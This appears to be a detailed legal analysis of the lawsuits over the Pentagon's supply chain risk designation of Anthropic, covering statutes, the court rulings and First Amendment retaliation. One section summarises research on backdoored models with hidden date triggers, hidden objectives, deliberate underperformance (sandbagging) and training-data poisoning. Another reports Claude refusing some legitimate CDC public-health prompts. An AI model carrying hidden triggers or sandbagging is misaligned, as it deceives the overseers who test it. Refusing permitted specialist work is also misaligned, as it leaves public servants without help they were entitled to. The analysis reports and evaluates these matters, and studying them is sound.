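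Another objection to the majority is that if Section 4713 lets the Secretary exclude any person, it could make Section 3252, the narrower statute about adversaries, redundant. This objection does little to help Anthropic because the statutes require different procedures. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, and Section 3252 does not. Congress could sensibly have given the Department a choice between a broad power with more process and a narrow one with less.

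### How far each power reaches

The two laws also apply to different purchases. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, described Section 3252 as "a tailored national security authority" that lets the Secretary override normal contracting to protect the most sensitive military systems. These include intelligence systems, command systems, and equipment integral to a weapon. The Secretary can also exclude a supplier from purchases of information technology that will become part of such a system, if tampering with the technology would endanger the system.

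The Secretary can reach subcontractors through the Department's purchasing rules, which let it withhold consent to a subcontract or direct contractors to exclude a source, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). But the rules don't cover equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". Judge Lin noted that nothing in Section 3252 lets the Secretary keep a company from serving other agencies, or requires contractors to stop doing business with it when their work is unrelated to national security systems.

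Section 4713 is broader. It lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier for the information technology the law covers. It also lets the agency bar subcontracts for that technology, but only those under which the supplier would perform work for the agency.

If a missile manufacturer builds Claude into its missiles' guidance software, both laws can cover that use. If it uses Claude to process routine travel claims for the Department, Section 4713 probably can cover that use, but Section 3252 probably cannot, because a travel system doesn't normally count as a national security system. If its personnel office uses Claude to write job advertisements, neither law seems to apply.

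The difference affects the March 5 order, in which the Department's Chief Information Officer told components to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" and applied the ban to all contracts with defense companies. Section 3252 alone could hardly have supported an order covering every network, including those used for routine administration, but section 4713 comes much closer to supporting it.

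### The order to military contractors

Hegseth's order of February 27 went beyond both laws. He barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which covers, for example, the missile maker's job advertisements. Neither his post nor the President's cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) told contractors three days later in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*.

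The government had conceded that no statute allowed this secondary boycott, but it tried to avoid a ruling by arguing that the order had no legal effect. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can review only a "final" agency action, one that completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. The government argued, roughly, that because Hegseth lacked the power to issue such an order, he could not have meant it, and there was therefore nothing to review.

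Judge Lin rejected this argument. She reasoned that if an agency could escape review by pointing out that it had no authority, the worst violations would be the hardest to challenge. The post came from the head of the Department, took effect "immediately" by its own terms and ended with "This decision is final." The government's own lawyers had written that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action".

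She relied on *CropLife America v. EPA* (2003), in which the D.C. Circuit treated an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding rule. The release had announced that the agency would not consider certain pesticide studies on people. The same reasoning presumably applies to an agency's post on X.

The order also had practical force. The Department has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced the boycott by quietly giving no new work to companies that kept using Claude. Several law firms had advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. At Judge Lin's hearing in March, the government's lawyer would not agree to a court order blocking this part of the post, saying the Department "will take action as needed". Hegseth still had not withdrawn the boycott order by August.

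Once the judge found the order final, the government's concession decided the claim. This was the easiest statutory question in either case. The D.C. Circuit's later ruling does not provide a legal basis for the boycott, since Section 4713 lets an agency control who works on its own purchases but not choose its contractors' other business partners.

Judge Lin called it a "close call" whether Hegseth's instruction to designate Anthropic was itself a final action, or whether the designation became final only with the formal paperwork of March 3. She left the question open and found the designation unlawful either way.

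### The civilian agencies

The formal designations under the two supply chain laws covered only the Department of War. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department acted on the Presidential Directive when they stopped using Claude. Anthropic challenged their actions under 5 U.S.C. § 558, a part of the Administrative Procedure Act that forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order except "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law".

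The government replied that the agencies were doing "internal IT housekeeping" when they chose among optional AI models. That might have been a strong defense in other circumstances, since agencies often drop software and nobody thinks they need a statute to do it. But Judge Lin considered how these decisions were made. One agency after another had announced within hours or days that it was cutting off Anthropic because the President had said so. The State Department's instructions to its staff gave "[p]er POTUS" as the reason. The orders also meant that Anthropic could no longer keep the agencies as customers or seek new business from them.

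The judge ruled on this claim against the Department of War and eight civilian agencies: the Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. She ruled in favor of Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA because, although they had taken steps to comply with the President's order, the record did not show that any of them had made a final decision. Anthropic dropped the claim against the remaining agencies, which had not acted on the order in any relevant way.

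Judge Lin held that these orders were not "authorized by law" because they violated the Constitution. She had already found that the Presidential Directive punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, and she applied those findings to the agencies that carried it out. She did not hold that an agency needs special permission from Congress to stop using a chatbot. Her Section 558 ruling on the civilian agencies therefore depends on her constitutional rulings, and an appeals court that reversed those would probably have to reverse it too.

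### The claim that Anthropic lost

Of Anthropic's five counts, only the separation of powers claim failed completely. Anthropic had argued that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given Trump the power to issue his directive.

The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so. Anthropic wanted Judge Lin to treat the Presidential Directive the same way.

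The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a President who exceeds a statute does not, for that reason alone, violate the Constitution. To win, Anthropic also had to show that Trump had clearly gone beyond "any background constitutional authority." Judge Lin found that Anthropic's brief references to four procurement statutes and to Congress's control of spending did not show this. Anthropic had cited the statutes as examples of the rules Congress has made about excluding companies from federal contracts, but had not sued over a breach of any of them.

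The result seems right. Truman took private property, while Trump told his own subordinates what not to buy and use. Because a President manages the executive branch, he has a much better claim to the second power than to the first, and Anthropic would have needed a detailed argument to overcome that claim.

Losing this count made little practical difference to Anthropic, because Judge Lin found the directive unlawful on other grounds. But those grounds depended heavily on why and how the President acted. She did not decide whether a President may order every agency to drop a supplier if the supplier first gets a hearing and the order does not mention its politics.

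## Could Anthropic interfere with Claude after delivering it?

Both supply chain statutes concern what someone might do to a product, so the courts also had to consider what Anthropic can do to Claude. Michael had warned that the company could disable the model or change its behavior during a military operation. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic cannot do either to a version already running on the Department's systems. But it could build something unwanted into the next version before delivering it, and the government's case came to depend on that possibility.

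### How Claude Gov reaches a military system

The fullest account comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He works for one of the parties, of course. But the Department and its contractors run and test the model themselves, so their engineers were well placed to contradict him, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called his evidence on this point "unrebutted". The government's lawyers even relied on his description of the testing when they asked for summary judgment. The process he described has four steps:

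| Step | What happens | What Anthropic can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains a new model | It chooses the training data, the values it wants the model to follow and the tasks it wants the model to refuse |
| Delivery | Anthropic provides the finished model to the Department or to a main contractor | It decides which model to hand over |
| Testing | The Department and outside cloud providers test the model before anyone uses it in operations | It responds to feedback and requests, but does not run or supervise the evaluation |
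| Operation | The Department or its contractor runs the approved model | It cannot read the prompts, and it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model |

Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to a prompt, and these stay fixed once the model is deployed. Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic cannot "update" Claude by sending out a correction to part of the code, as companies do with ordinary software. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and the new model goes through the tests again. Testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with what people would answer.

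Anthropic often supplies Claude to users through another company. Defense and intelligence agencies first got Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the government, according to the court text reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Claude Gov, the version for government use, can analyze documents marked Top Secret.

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, relied on these facts at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. He told the judges that the company could not alter its AI tools without the military's permission, Bloomberg Government reported.

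### What the contract forbids and what Claude refuses

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude against misuse in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, a process developers call alignment. It runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. It also requires customers to accept a usage policy.

The live safeguards are much weaker in Claude Gov. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's answer. The usage policy, which contained the two limits in dispute, was purely contractual.

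If an analyst had used Claude Gov to search location data on millions of Americans, the Department would have broken its promise. But the contract could not have stopped Claude from doing the work, and Anthropic would not have known. By contrast, a refusal that Anthropic has trained into the model, such as its refusal to help make biological weapons, can affect the answer no matter who is asking, even if the contract allows the request.

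The two can overlap. Anthropic also trains Claude on broad principles, such as respect for privacy, and a model trained this way might refuse the analyst's request even though nobody had taught it to enforce the contract. This worry is more serious than most of what Michael described. But signing the "all lawful uses" term would not have fixed it, because Claude would still have refused the same requests.

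### The claims about a model already in use

Anthropic would need a connection to the running model to shut off Claude remotely during an operation, and Judge Lin found nothing in the administrative record that described one. Anthropic could refuse to supply new versions, but the Department would still have a working older model.

Ramasamy's evidence covers only models deployed on government systems, but some defense contractors use the ordinary commercial version. That version has safeguards that can intervene, and Anthropic can presumably close a commercial customer's account, as most online services can. A contractor that depended on commercial Claude for military work could therefore lose it suddenly. This danger was more realistic than a kill switch inside a classified network, but Michael's memorandum did not raise it. A rule about which version contractors may use might have been enough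 to address it.

Bot Mutiny reports that Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic can do this while a model is in training. After delivery, it could change the weights on a military system only by training a replacement and getting it through the Department's tests. Claude would not change during an operation unless someone on the military's side installed a new version.

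According to Ramasamy's evidence, a deployed model is static, so Anthropic cannot make it worse by introducing new data, as Michael feared it could. A fixed model can still become less useful as the world changes, for example when an enemy starts using equipment that did not exist during training. Engineers call this problem "drift", and it affects every vendor's models. The usual fix is a newer version, but the government later said it feared new versions.

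Judge Lin found that nothing in the administrative record explained "even at a high level" what technology would give Anthropic a backdoor, or secret way into Claude. AI researchers also use "backdoor" to mean a hidden trigger, such as a phrase or a date, that makes a model behave differently. Such a trigger can work without a connection to Anthropic after delivery, so Ramasamy's evidence about access does not rule it out.

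**Hidden bias.** A developer could also make a model give slightly worse answers on certain subjects, deliberately or by accident. This would not require access after delivery either. It is the hardest to disprove of the dangers Michael raised, because a biased answer looks much like an ordinary mistake. Testers might catch it by comparing Claude's work with that of people or other models, if they thought to test the right subject. The administrative record did not cover whether the Department could test for hidden biases, or why its tests would fail to find them.

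### The risk in the next version

The government narrowed its case to the risk of a poisoned update, which did not depend on Anthropic having access to Claude after delivery. Judge Lin found the change revealing. She reasoned that if Michael had really believed Anthropic was reasonably likely to switch off a model in battle, that risk would have been central to the case for the designation.

The remaining theory relies on the "black box" argument. Even the people who trained a large model cannot yet read its weights the way an expert can read ordinary code. So the Department has to judge Claude mainly by its behavior, and a model that behaves well in a thousand tests might behave badly in the next one.

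Research on hidden behavior in AI models gives the government some support. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. In 2025 Anthropic published an exercise in which four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

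Later that year, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar contest with models that deliberately performed worse than they could. The testers could not reliably tell these models from ones that were actually weak, although extra training tended to bring out a model's hidden ability. In early 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that finds some kinds of hidden triggers, but it needs access to the model's weights.

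These experiments suggest that testers can sometimes find deliberately hidden behavior, especially if they can look inside the model, but that passing a test is weak evidence that nothing is hidden. The evaluation Ramasamy described uses prompts, which are good at finding ordinary faults but much worse at finding a trigger that the testers would have to guess. Judge Lin accepted that many defense technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected.

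But the same experiments give no reason to single out Anthropic. The methods for hiding a behavior work on large language models in general, and people outside the vendor could use them too. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents in the training data could give a model a hidden trigger, and that larger models needed no more than smaller ones. Developers train on huge amounts of internet text, so an outsider might be able to plant such documents in any developer's training data.

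Vendors can still differ in how carefully they guard their training data, how much access they give the customer's testers, and what they want the model to do. The government did not argue that Anthropic was worse on the first two, which left only its distrust of the company. The Department could have had a good technical reason to examine every vendor's new models more closely, but it would have needed a different reason to exclude only one vendor.

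### The refusals at the CDC

The government did have one documented case of Claude failing a federal agency. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The CDC has to ask about dangerous germs to track outbreaks, so some of its questions may well have resembled those that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse.

The CDC was using the general commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Ramasamy said that when Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners so that the CDC could use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. An email in the record describes the issue as "now almost resolved". Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the restrictions had been introduced maliciously or even carelessly, or that it was unhappy with the solution. Ramasamy also told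 her that, apart from the negotiations over the two limits, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance.

The government's lawyers cited the incident repeatedly in their briefs, but it is very poor evidence of sabotage. The user could see the refusals, which seem to have come from a mismatch between a cautious product and a specialist customer.

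It is better evidence of a more ordinary problem, which could happen without anyone intending it. Anthropic's staff had made choices about what the public should be able to ask, and those choices obstructed public servants doing their jobs. The CDC could wait for engineers to fix the problem, but a military unit might not be able to.

The D.C. Circuit majority gave weight to past refusals because it read Section 4713 to mean that a supplier can "manipulate" a product openly and with good intentions. On that reading, a trained refusal counts as the act the law describes, and a past refusal shows that the danger is real.

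One weakness in this reasoning is that it uses the behavior of one version of Claude to predict that of another. Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse less than the commercial model, so the commercial model's refusals are little evidence of how often Claude Gov would refuse a soldier. The majority could answer that the exclusion also covered contractors, who may be using the commercial model. That is a fair answer for contractors, but for the Department's own systems, the more relevant evidence would be how Claude Gov had performed there.

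The majority also relied on the dispute over a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court's record linked that dispute to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But a contract disagreement cannot by itself make Claude stop working. It becomes a technical risk only if Anthropic would respond by training the next version to refuse, so this part of the majority's case also depends on future versions.

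### How each court reviewed the evidence

Both courts were supposed to review the Pentagon's reasoning, not decide for themselves whether Claude was safe. To decide whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a judge asks if the agency considered the right factors and gave an explanation that fits its evidence. A decision can pass this test and still be wrong. The Supreme Court described the main ways to fail it in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after the government had dropped a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in cars. An agency fails if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to be a product of expertise.

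The government's explanation must also be its real reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had decided to add the question before they looked for a reason.

Judge Lin thought that something similar had happened to Anthropic. Hegseth ordered the designation on Friday, February 27, and Michael produced the factual basis for it on Monday. The government answered that an official may have a preference before his staff complete their analysis, and cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), a case about a border policy. She replied that the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider a question it had already studied. Here, apart from the vendor's report, all the records offered to support the designation dated from March 2 or 3 or from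 the lawsuit itself. The record contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic from the years before that.

She was also troubled by who wrote the risk assessment. The Department's regulations assign it to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael, whose job is research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. He explained that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, but the regulations had not changed. This matters for the evidence as well as the procedure, because an intelligence official would have been a more natural person to ask whether a company was likely to commit sabotage.

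Judge Lin also considered the government's later behavior. She admitted Michael's "very close" email of March 4, which was not in the administrative record, as further evidence of pretext, but wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without it. By itself the email is ambiguous, because an official who feared a supplier might still want a deal that restored his trust in it.

The government's dealings over Mythos are harder to explain. After briefing senior officials at several agencies, Anthropic announced this new model for defensive cybersecurity work in April 2026. That month Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such help from a suspected saboteur.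 It might have argued that Mythos was useful enough to justify the risk, but that would have weakened its argument that only a complete exclusion of Anthropic could protect national security.

Judge Lin faulted the Department for giving an implausible reason that its own evidence contradicted, apparently not considering milder measures, and changing its explanation during the lawsuit.

Anthropic made a similar argument in its D.C. Circuit brief, contending that Hegseth had identified no genuine supply chain risk and had not reasonably considered narrower purchasing restrictions or "operational controls". An operational control might be a rule that units keep an approved version of Claude until testers have finished checking its replacement. The majority nevertheless found that the Department had "ample support" for its conclusion.

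Most of the difference comes from the two definitions. Judge Lin, in California, looked for a reason to expect secret sabotage. The majority in Washington needed only a risk that Anthropic would train Claude to decline some tasks, which the company had publicly described doing, so the government needed much less proof there.

The majority's record probably also included more material from the Department. According to Bot Mutiny, the Department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. A decision upheld after the company objects looks less hasty than one made over a weekend, even if the same official ordered and reviewed it.

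Still, the two courts disagreed less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Neither found that Anthropic could interfere with a running model or that it intended any harm. If the full D.C. Circuit adopted Judge Henderson's narrower reading on rehearing, the refusals at the CDC would matter much less, since Anthropic never hid them. The Department would then need evidence that the company might act deceptively, which is what Judge Lin looked for.

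## Was Anthropic punished for its speech?

Judge Lin saw no sound reason to expect sabotage and concluded that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for criticizing it. The D.C. Circuit majority instead concluded that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. These explanations are hard to separate because Anthropic refused in public and gave its reasons at length. Amodei's statement of February 26, for instance, both rejected the Department's terms and contributed to a public debate about AI.

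### What Anthropic had to prove

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for what they say. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a test that requires a speaker claiming retaliation to show three things: that the Constitution protects the speech, that the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the speech was "a substantial motivating factor" in that response.

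The speech need not have been the officials' only motive, but the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. The Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), about a teacher who lost his job after making obscene gestures at students and calling a radio station about his school's dress code. The Court did not want him to keep his job because of the call if he would have lost it anyway. Judge Lin stressed that the government must show it *would* have made the same decision, not just that it *could* lawfully have done so.

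Judge Katsas stated the test more briefly in the D.C. Circuit. In the passage that Reason reproduces, the speaker must prove that the speech "caused the materially adverse action". The difference could matter if nobody can tell what the Department would have done had Anthropic stayed silent. The government would then lose under Judge Lin's version, while Anthropic would seem to lose under Katsas's. *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*, from the conservative think tank AEI, likewise lists a decisive retaliatory motive among the things the plaintiff must show.

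### Can a contract dispute involve speech?

The government's lawyers told Judge Lin that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue", because the dispute was only about a contract. Dorf, the Cornell law professor, gave them some support in Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026). He called Anthropic's stance principled and "even noble", but wrote that "the refusal itself is not speech." That seems right, because otherwise any supplier that rejected a contract term could turn a failed negotiation into a constitutional case.

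Judge Lin held that Anthropic was speaking when it told the Department, in private and in public, its limits and its practical and moral reasons for them, so she did not need to treat the refusal itself as speech. She relied on two Supreme Court cases to show that the First Amendment still protects speech in a business setting.

In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), an Illinois state employee objected to paying fees to the union that bargained for him. The Court held that what a union tells the government in bargaining can be speech of great public concern, since it affects public spending, for example. Judge Lin reasoned that the same must be true when a company and the Pentagon negotiate over how the military may use AI. She also relied on *Vullo*, the case about the New York regulator and the National Rifle Association (NRA), for the point that officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by targeting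 a speaker's "business practices and relationships" and calling these "nonexpressive activity".

*Vullo* closely resembles the secondary boycott, because an official there also allegedly pressed other companies to drop the speaker. But neither case helps much with the question of motive. The NRA's advocacy was about guns, while the regulator oversaw insurance, so any mention of guns in her dealings with insurers looked suspicious. Anthropic's speech and its contract dispute were about the same two limits, so an official angry only about the contract would have talked about many of the same things as one angry about the speech.

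The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on the safe use of AI. In the opinion's opening summary, Katsas contrasted the refused term with Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology", whereas Judge Lin was mainly concerned with Anthropic's criticism of the Department's own demands. Anthropic had supported AI regulation for years, but its public quarrel with the Department was only weeks old when Hegseth acted. It is much easier to believe that he was indifferent to the older speech than to the quarrel.

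Both courts readily accepted that there was a chilling effect. The government did not dispute it in California, and the appeals court majority wrote that excluding Claude "plainly qualifies" as a materially adverse action. In April, the same appeals court had observed that Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled" during the lawsuit, MeriTalk reported. The two statements are consistent because the test is whether the action would deter an ordinary speaker, and a company with Anthropic's money and lawyers may keep speaking when a smaller one would not.

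Another theory might have avoided the question of motive. In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that this case probably gave Anthropic a separate claim. Dorf on Law treats the claim as arguable, since language models are in a sense "built out of expression", but takes no view on whether it would succeed. One difficulty is that Anthropic's two limits were only contract clauses, which Anthropic could have deleted without changing Claude. The theory would fit better if the Department had ordered Anthropic to train a new model that refused less.

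### The posts and the memo

Judge Lin thought officials had come close to stating in writing that they were punishing Anthropic for its speech, which officials rarely do. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric", "virtue-signaling" and "ideology" in the same post that ordered the designation, and Trump called the company "RADICAL LEFT" and "WOKE" in his own order. Turning down a contract term does not make a company left-wing, so Trump must have been referring at least partly to its views.

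Katsas pointed to other phrases in Hegseth's post, which called Anthropic's behavior a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the government, demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose, and accused the company of wanting a veto. The majority concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual" and wrote that heated language like Hegseth's "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an executive action is lawful. The Supreme Court took a somewhat similar approach in 2018, when it upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries even though he had called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States as a candidate.

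Both judges quoted the post accurately, and it supports both of them. Hegseth was angry about the refusal and about the way Anthropic had defended it. Under Judge Lin's test, speech can be a substantial motive even when there is another one.

She was less convincing on the word "strong-arm", which appears in both posts. She took it to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been respectful and Amodei had offered to help the Department switch suppliers. That reading fits Hegseth's post fairly well, since he used the word in the same sentence as "sanctimonious rhetoric". But Trump wrote that Anthropic was trying to force the Department to obey its "Terms of Service", which sounds like a complaint about the contract.

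Judge Lin also thought it made "little sense" to announce the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun, unless the aim was to make an example of Anthropic. The announcement is some evidence of that aim, but weaker evidence than it would be in another administration, because Trump announces all sorts of decisions on social media.

The Michael memo is harder to dismiss as rhetoric because Michael wrote it as an official risk assessment, which was supposed to give the Department's reasons. He complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW". He also held Anthropic's questions about a military operation against it, and those were speech too, though private.

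Judge Lin wrote that the risk had escalated "principally" because of Anthropic's conduct in the press. That overstates what Michael wrote, because he mentioned the contract terms and the alleged approval role first. But the press statements can be a substantial motive without coming first.

The government's lawyers answered that the statements were signs that Anthropic might turn to sabotage. The law allows this kind of reasoning. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use a defendant's words as evidence of motive or intent. If Amodei had said that he would cripple any model used in a war he disliked, the Department could certainly have acted on it. But he said in public that the military makes military decisions, and that Anthropic would help it change suppliers. His statements showed that he disagreed with the Department, not that he would deceive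 it.

The government also relied on the leaked internal memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", which Michael cited in his March 17 declaration. But the press published the memo on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, and Judge Lin found no sign that the Department had seen it earlier. The memo therefore cannot explain the designation. If anything, citing it hurt the government, which was now using more of Amodei's criticism as a reason to distrust his company.

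The civilian agencies were carrying out the President's order, so the relevant motive was mostly his. GSA announced that it stood with him "in rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on the speech claim against every agency that had taken part. The government won on that claim only for four agencies that had taken no action, including the Social Security Administration and the National Endowment for the Arts, and for the heads of those four.

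### The government's explanation

The order of events is the government's best evidence. The Department expanded its work with Anthropic in 2025, even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and kept negotiating after Amodei published his January essay.

The government carried out its threat only after Anthropic had rejected the "all lawful uses" term. The majority found this sequence persuasive and wrote that it could "discern no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion.

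Judge Lin used many of the same dates, but she pointed out that the Department had also worked under the two limits for two years. It was strange that nobody had noticed a danger in that time if the limits themselves made the company dangerous. Officials first raised a supply chain risk after newspapers had begun to report on the dispute, and they acted the day after Amodei's public statement.

The Department's long tolerance is therefore weak evidence for either side. It had put up with both Anthropic's advocacy and its contract limits, so its tolerance of one cannot show that the other was the cause. The changes in its behavior are more useful evidence. In the fall of 2025, before the public quarrel, the Department began demanding that Anthropic drop all its restrictions, and on January 9 Hegseth made "any lawful use" a general policy. This supports the government, because it shows that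 the Department objected to the limits before Anthropic's publicity. But for months the Department treated its objection as a matter for negotiation, and it began to talk of a security risk later, during the publicity.

Administration officials also contributed to that publicity. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the Department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and connected the remark to the talks with Anthropic. In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise", and Amodei objected to public comments by "senior administration officials".

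The government's lawyers also cited the continued talks as a sign that speech was not the problem. Judge Lin thought instead that Michael was trying to get a contract while Hegseth and Trump were preparing a public punishment. She found it plausible that the government would have "quietly made a deal" after making an example of Anthropic. Her theory is possible and fits the odd overlap in early March, but it is difficult to disprove, since both continued talks and broken-off talks could count as signs of retaliation.

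### The threat to compel, the March email and Mythos

Several of the government's other actions are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. For example, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which, as Judge Lin observed, would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

A product can be both essential and risky, like natural gas imported from a rival country. But invoking the Act would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, without the limits it cared about most. If Hegseth believed the company might secretly poison its next model, compelling it to deliver one would have been reckless, because a resentful supplier has more reason to commit sabotage than a willing one.

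Michael's "very close" email raises a similar difficulty, because he sent it two days after approving his memo. In the email, he wrote that he hoped the new language would work, "as I am running out of time." He sounds like a negotiator with a deadline, not someone who expected the other side to tamper with military software.

Anthropic held talks with the White House in April about Mythos, its cybersecurity model, and called them "productive and constructive". It also gave government partners access to the model and committed substantial resources to securing important software at no cost to national security customers. News outlets reported around then that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA, like the National Security Agency, had begun deploying it. Judge Lin wrote in August that the government was still discussing how to collaborate.

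This is weaker evidence than the Defense Production Act threat, because it came later. Some of the officials were different, and a government may change its mind about a company that offers something new and valuable. The March injunction had also blocked the President's order, so civilian agencies were free to deal with Anthropic again. The National Security Agency's reported use is harder for the government to explain, because the agency belongs to the Department of War, whose designation under Section 4713 was still in force.

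This evidence casts doubt on the government's stated fear, but it does not by itself prove that speech was the real reason for the designation. The Department may simply have wanted Claude without restrictions and used whatever threats it had to get it. On that view, the Defense Production Act and the supply chain designation were both ways to pressure Anthropic, and Michael kept negotiating because the Department still wanted the contract. That would be an abuse of a law about sabotage, and a court could strike down the designation for that reason, but it would not be retaliation for speech.

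This possibility is the main weakness in Judge Lin's argument from inconsistency. To find that the designation was retaliatory and not just pretextual, she needed direct evidence that Anthropic's speech mattered, so she had to rely on the posts and the memo.

### What if Anthropic had refused quietly?

Under the *Mt. Healthy* rule, the case depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had rejected the term without publicly criticizing the Department. The government said it "still would have assessed the same risk".

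Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum supports this. He tied the designation to the contract term and, as far as Anthropic has described, to nothing else. He also threatened that day to cut the company off from other agencies and from everyone affiliated with the Department, so the breadth of the punishment was not a reaction to Amodei's statement two days later. If Anthropic had signed, it would almost certainly have avoided punishment, whatever Amodei had said in his essay.

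Judge Lin rejected this account partly because the government's lawyers said they feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. She took this to mean that signing would not have saved Anthropic. It is fair to hold lawyers to their arguments, but these arguments are a poor guide to what Hegseth would have done in February, because he had said that signing would be enough.

The ultimatum shows that without Anthropic's refusal, the government would not have acted as it did, but the publicity may have been necessary too. The dispute was already in the newspapers when Hegseth made his threat. A vendor that refused quietly might only have lost its contract, as usually happens when a buyer and a seller cannot agree. The government had never used such a designation against an American company, so it could not point to a silent supplier that it had treated the same way.

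The government had the burden of proof, and Michael had listed the press statements among the reasons a "potentially manageable" negotiation had become a national security threat. The government would struggle to prove that those statements made no difference after its own official had written that they did. Judge Lin's conclusion therefore seems reasonable, although the question was closer than she suggested.

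### The balance for government contractors

The government also had an argument that could apply even if Anthropic's speech had played a part in the designation. A government has more power over the speech of its employees than over that of citizens in general. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had fired a teacher for a letter to a newspaper criticizing how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher, but only after weighing his interest in speaking on public issues against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended this balancing test to government contractors. That case involved a trash hauler who had lost his county contract after criticizing the county's leaders.

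The protection is weaker because an office cannot function if every remark by an employee gives him a constitutional right to keep his job. The same applies to some extent to the firms that an agency hires. The Department might argue that it cannot run a war with a supplier that attacks it in the press.

Judge Lin held that the *Pickering* balance did not apply because it covers only what a government does as an employer or customer, such as ending a contract or refusing to award one. Here the government had also ordered private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, permanently barred it from all federal work and publicly branded it an adversary. Making a public example of Anthropic was meant to influence others, probably other AI companies and defense contractors. Lin considered the measures an exercise of sovereign power, which a government has over everyone. The government's lawyer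 had conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* does not cover actions beyond maintaining or ending contracts, and that she should consider the measures as a whole.

She then applied the *Pickering* balance anyway and reached the same result. The test requires that the speech be about a matter of public concern. The government argued that Anthropic had merely aired its objections to a contract, but she found that it was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI. To outweigh Anthropic's interest in speaking, the government cited its loss of trust in the company, which it attributed to Anthropic's questions and usage limits, the refusals at the CDC and the remark about a military operation. She accepted that national security is a weighty interest, but found that the measures went far beyond any reasonable effort to deal with a "hypothetical risk" that Anthropic might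 poison a model. They applied even to agencies with no national security role and commercial deals unrelated to the military.

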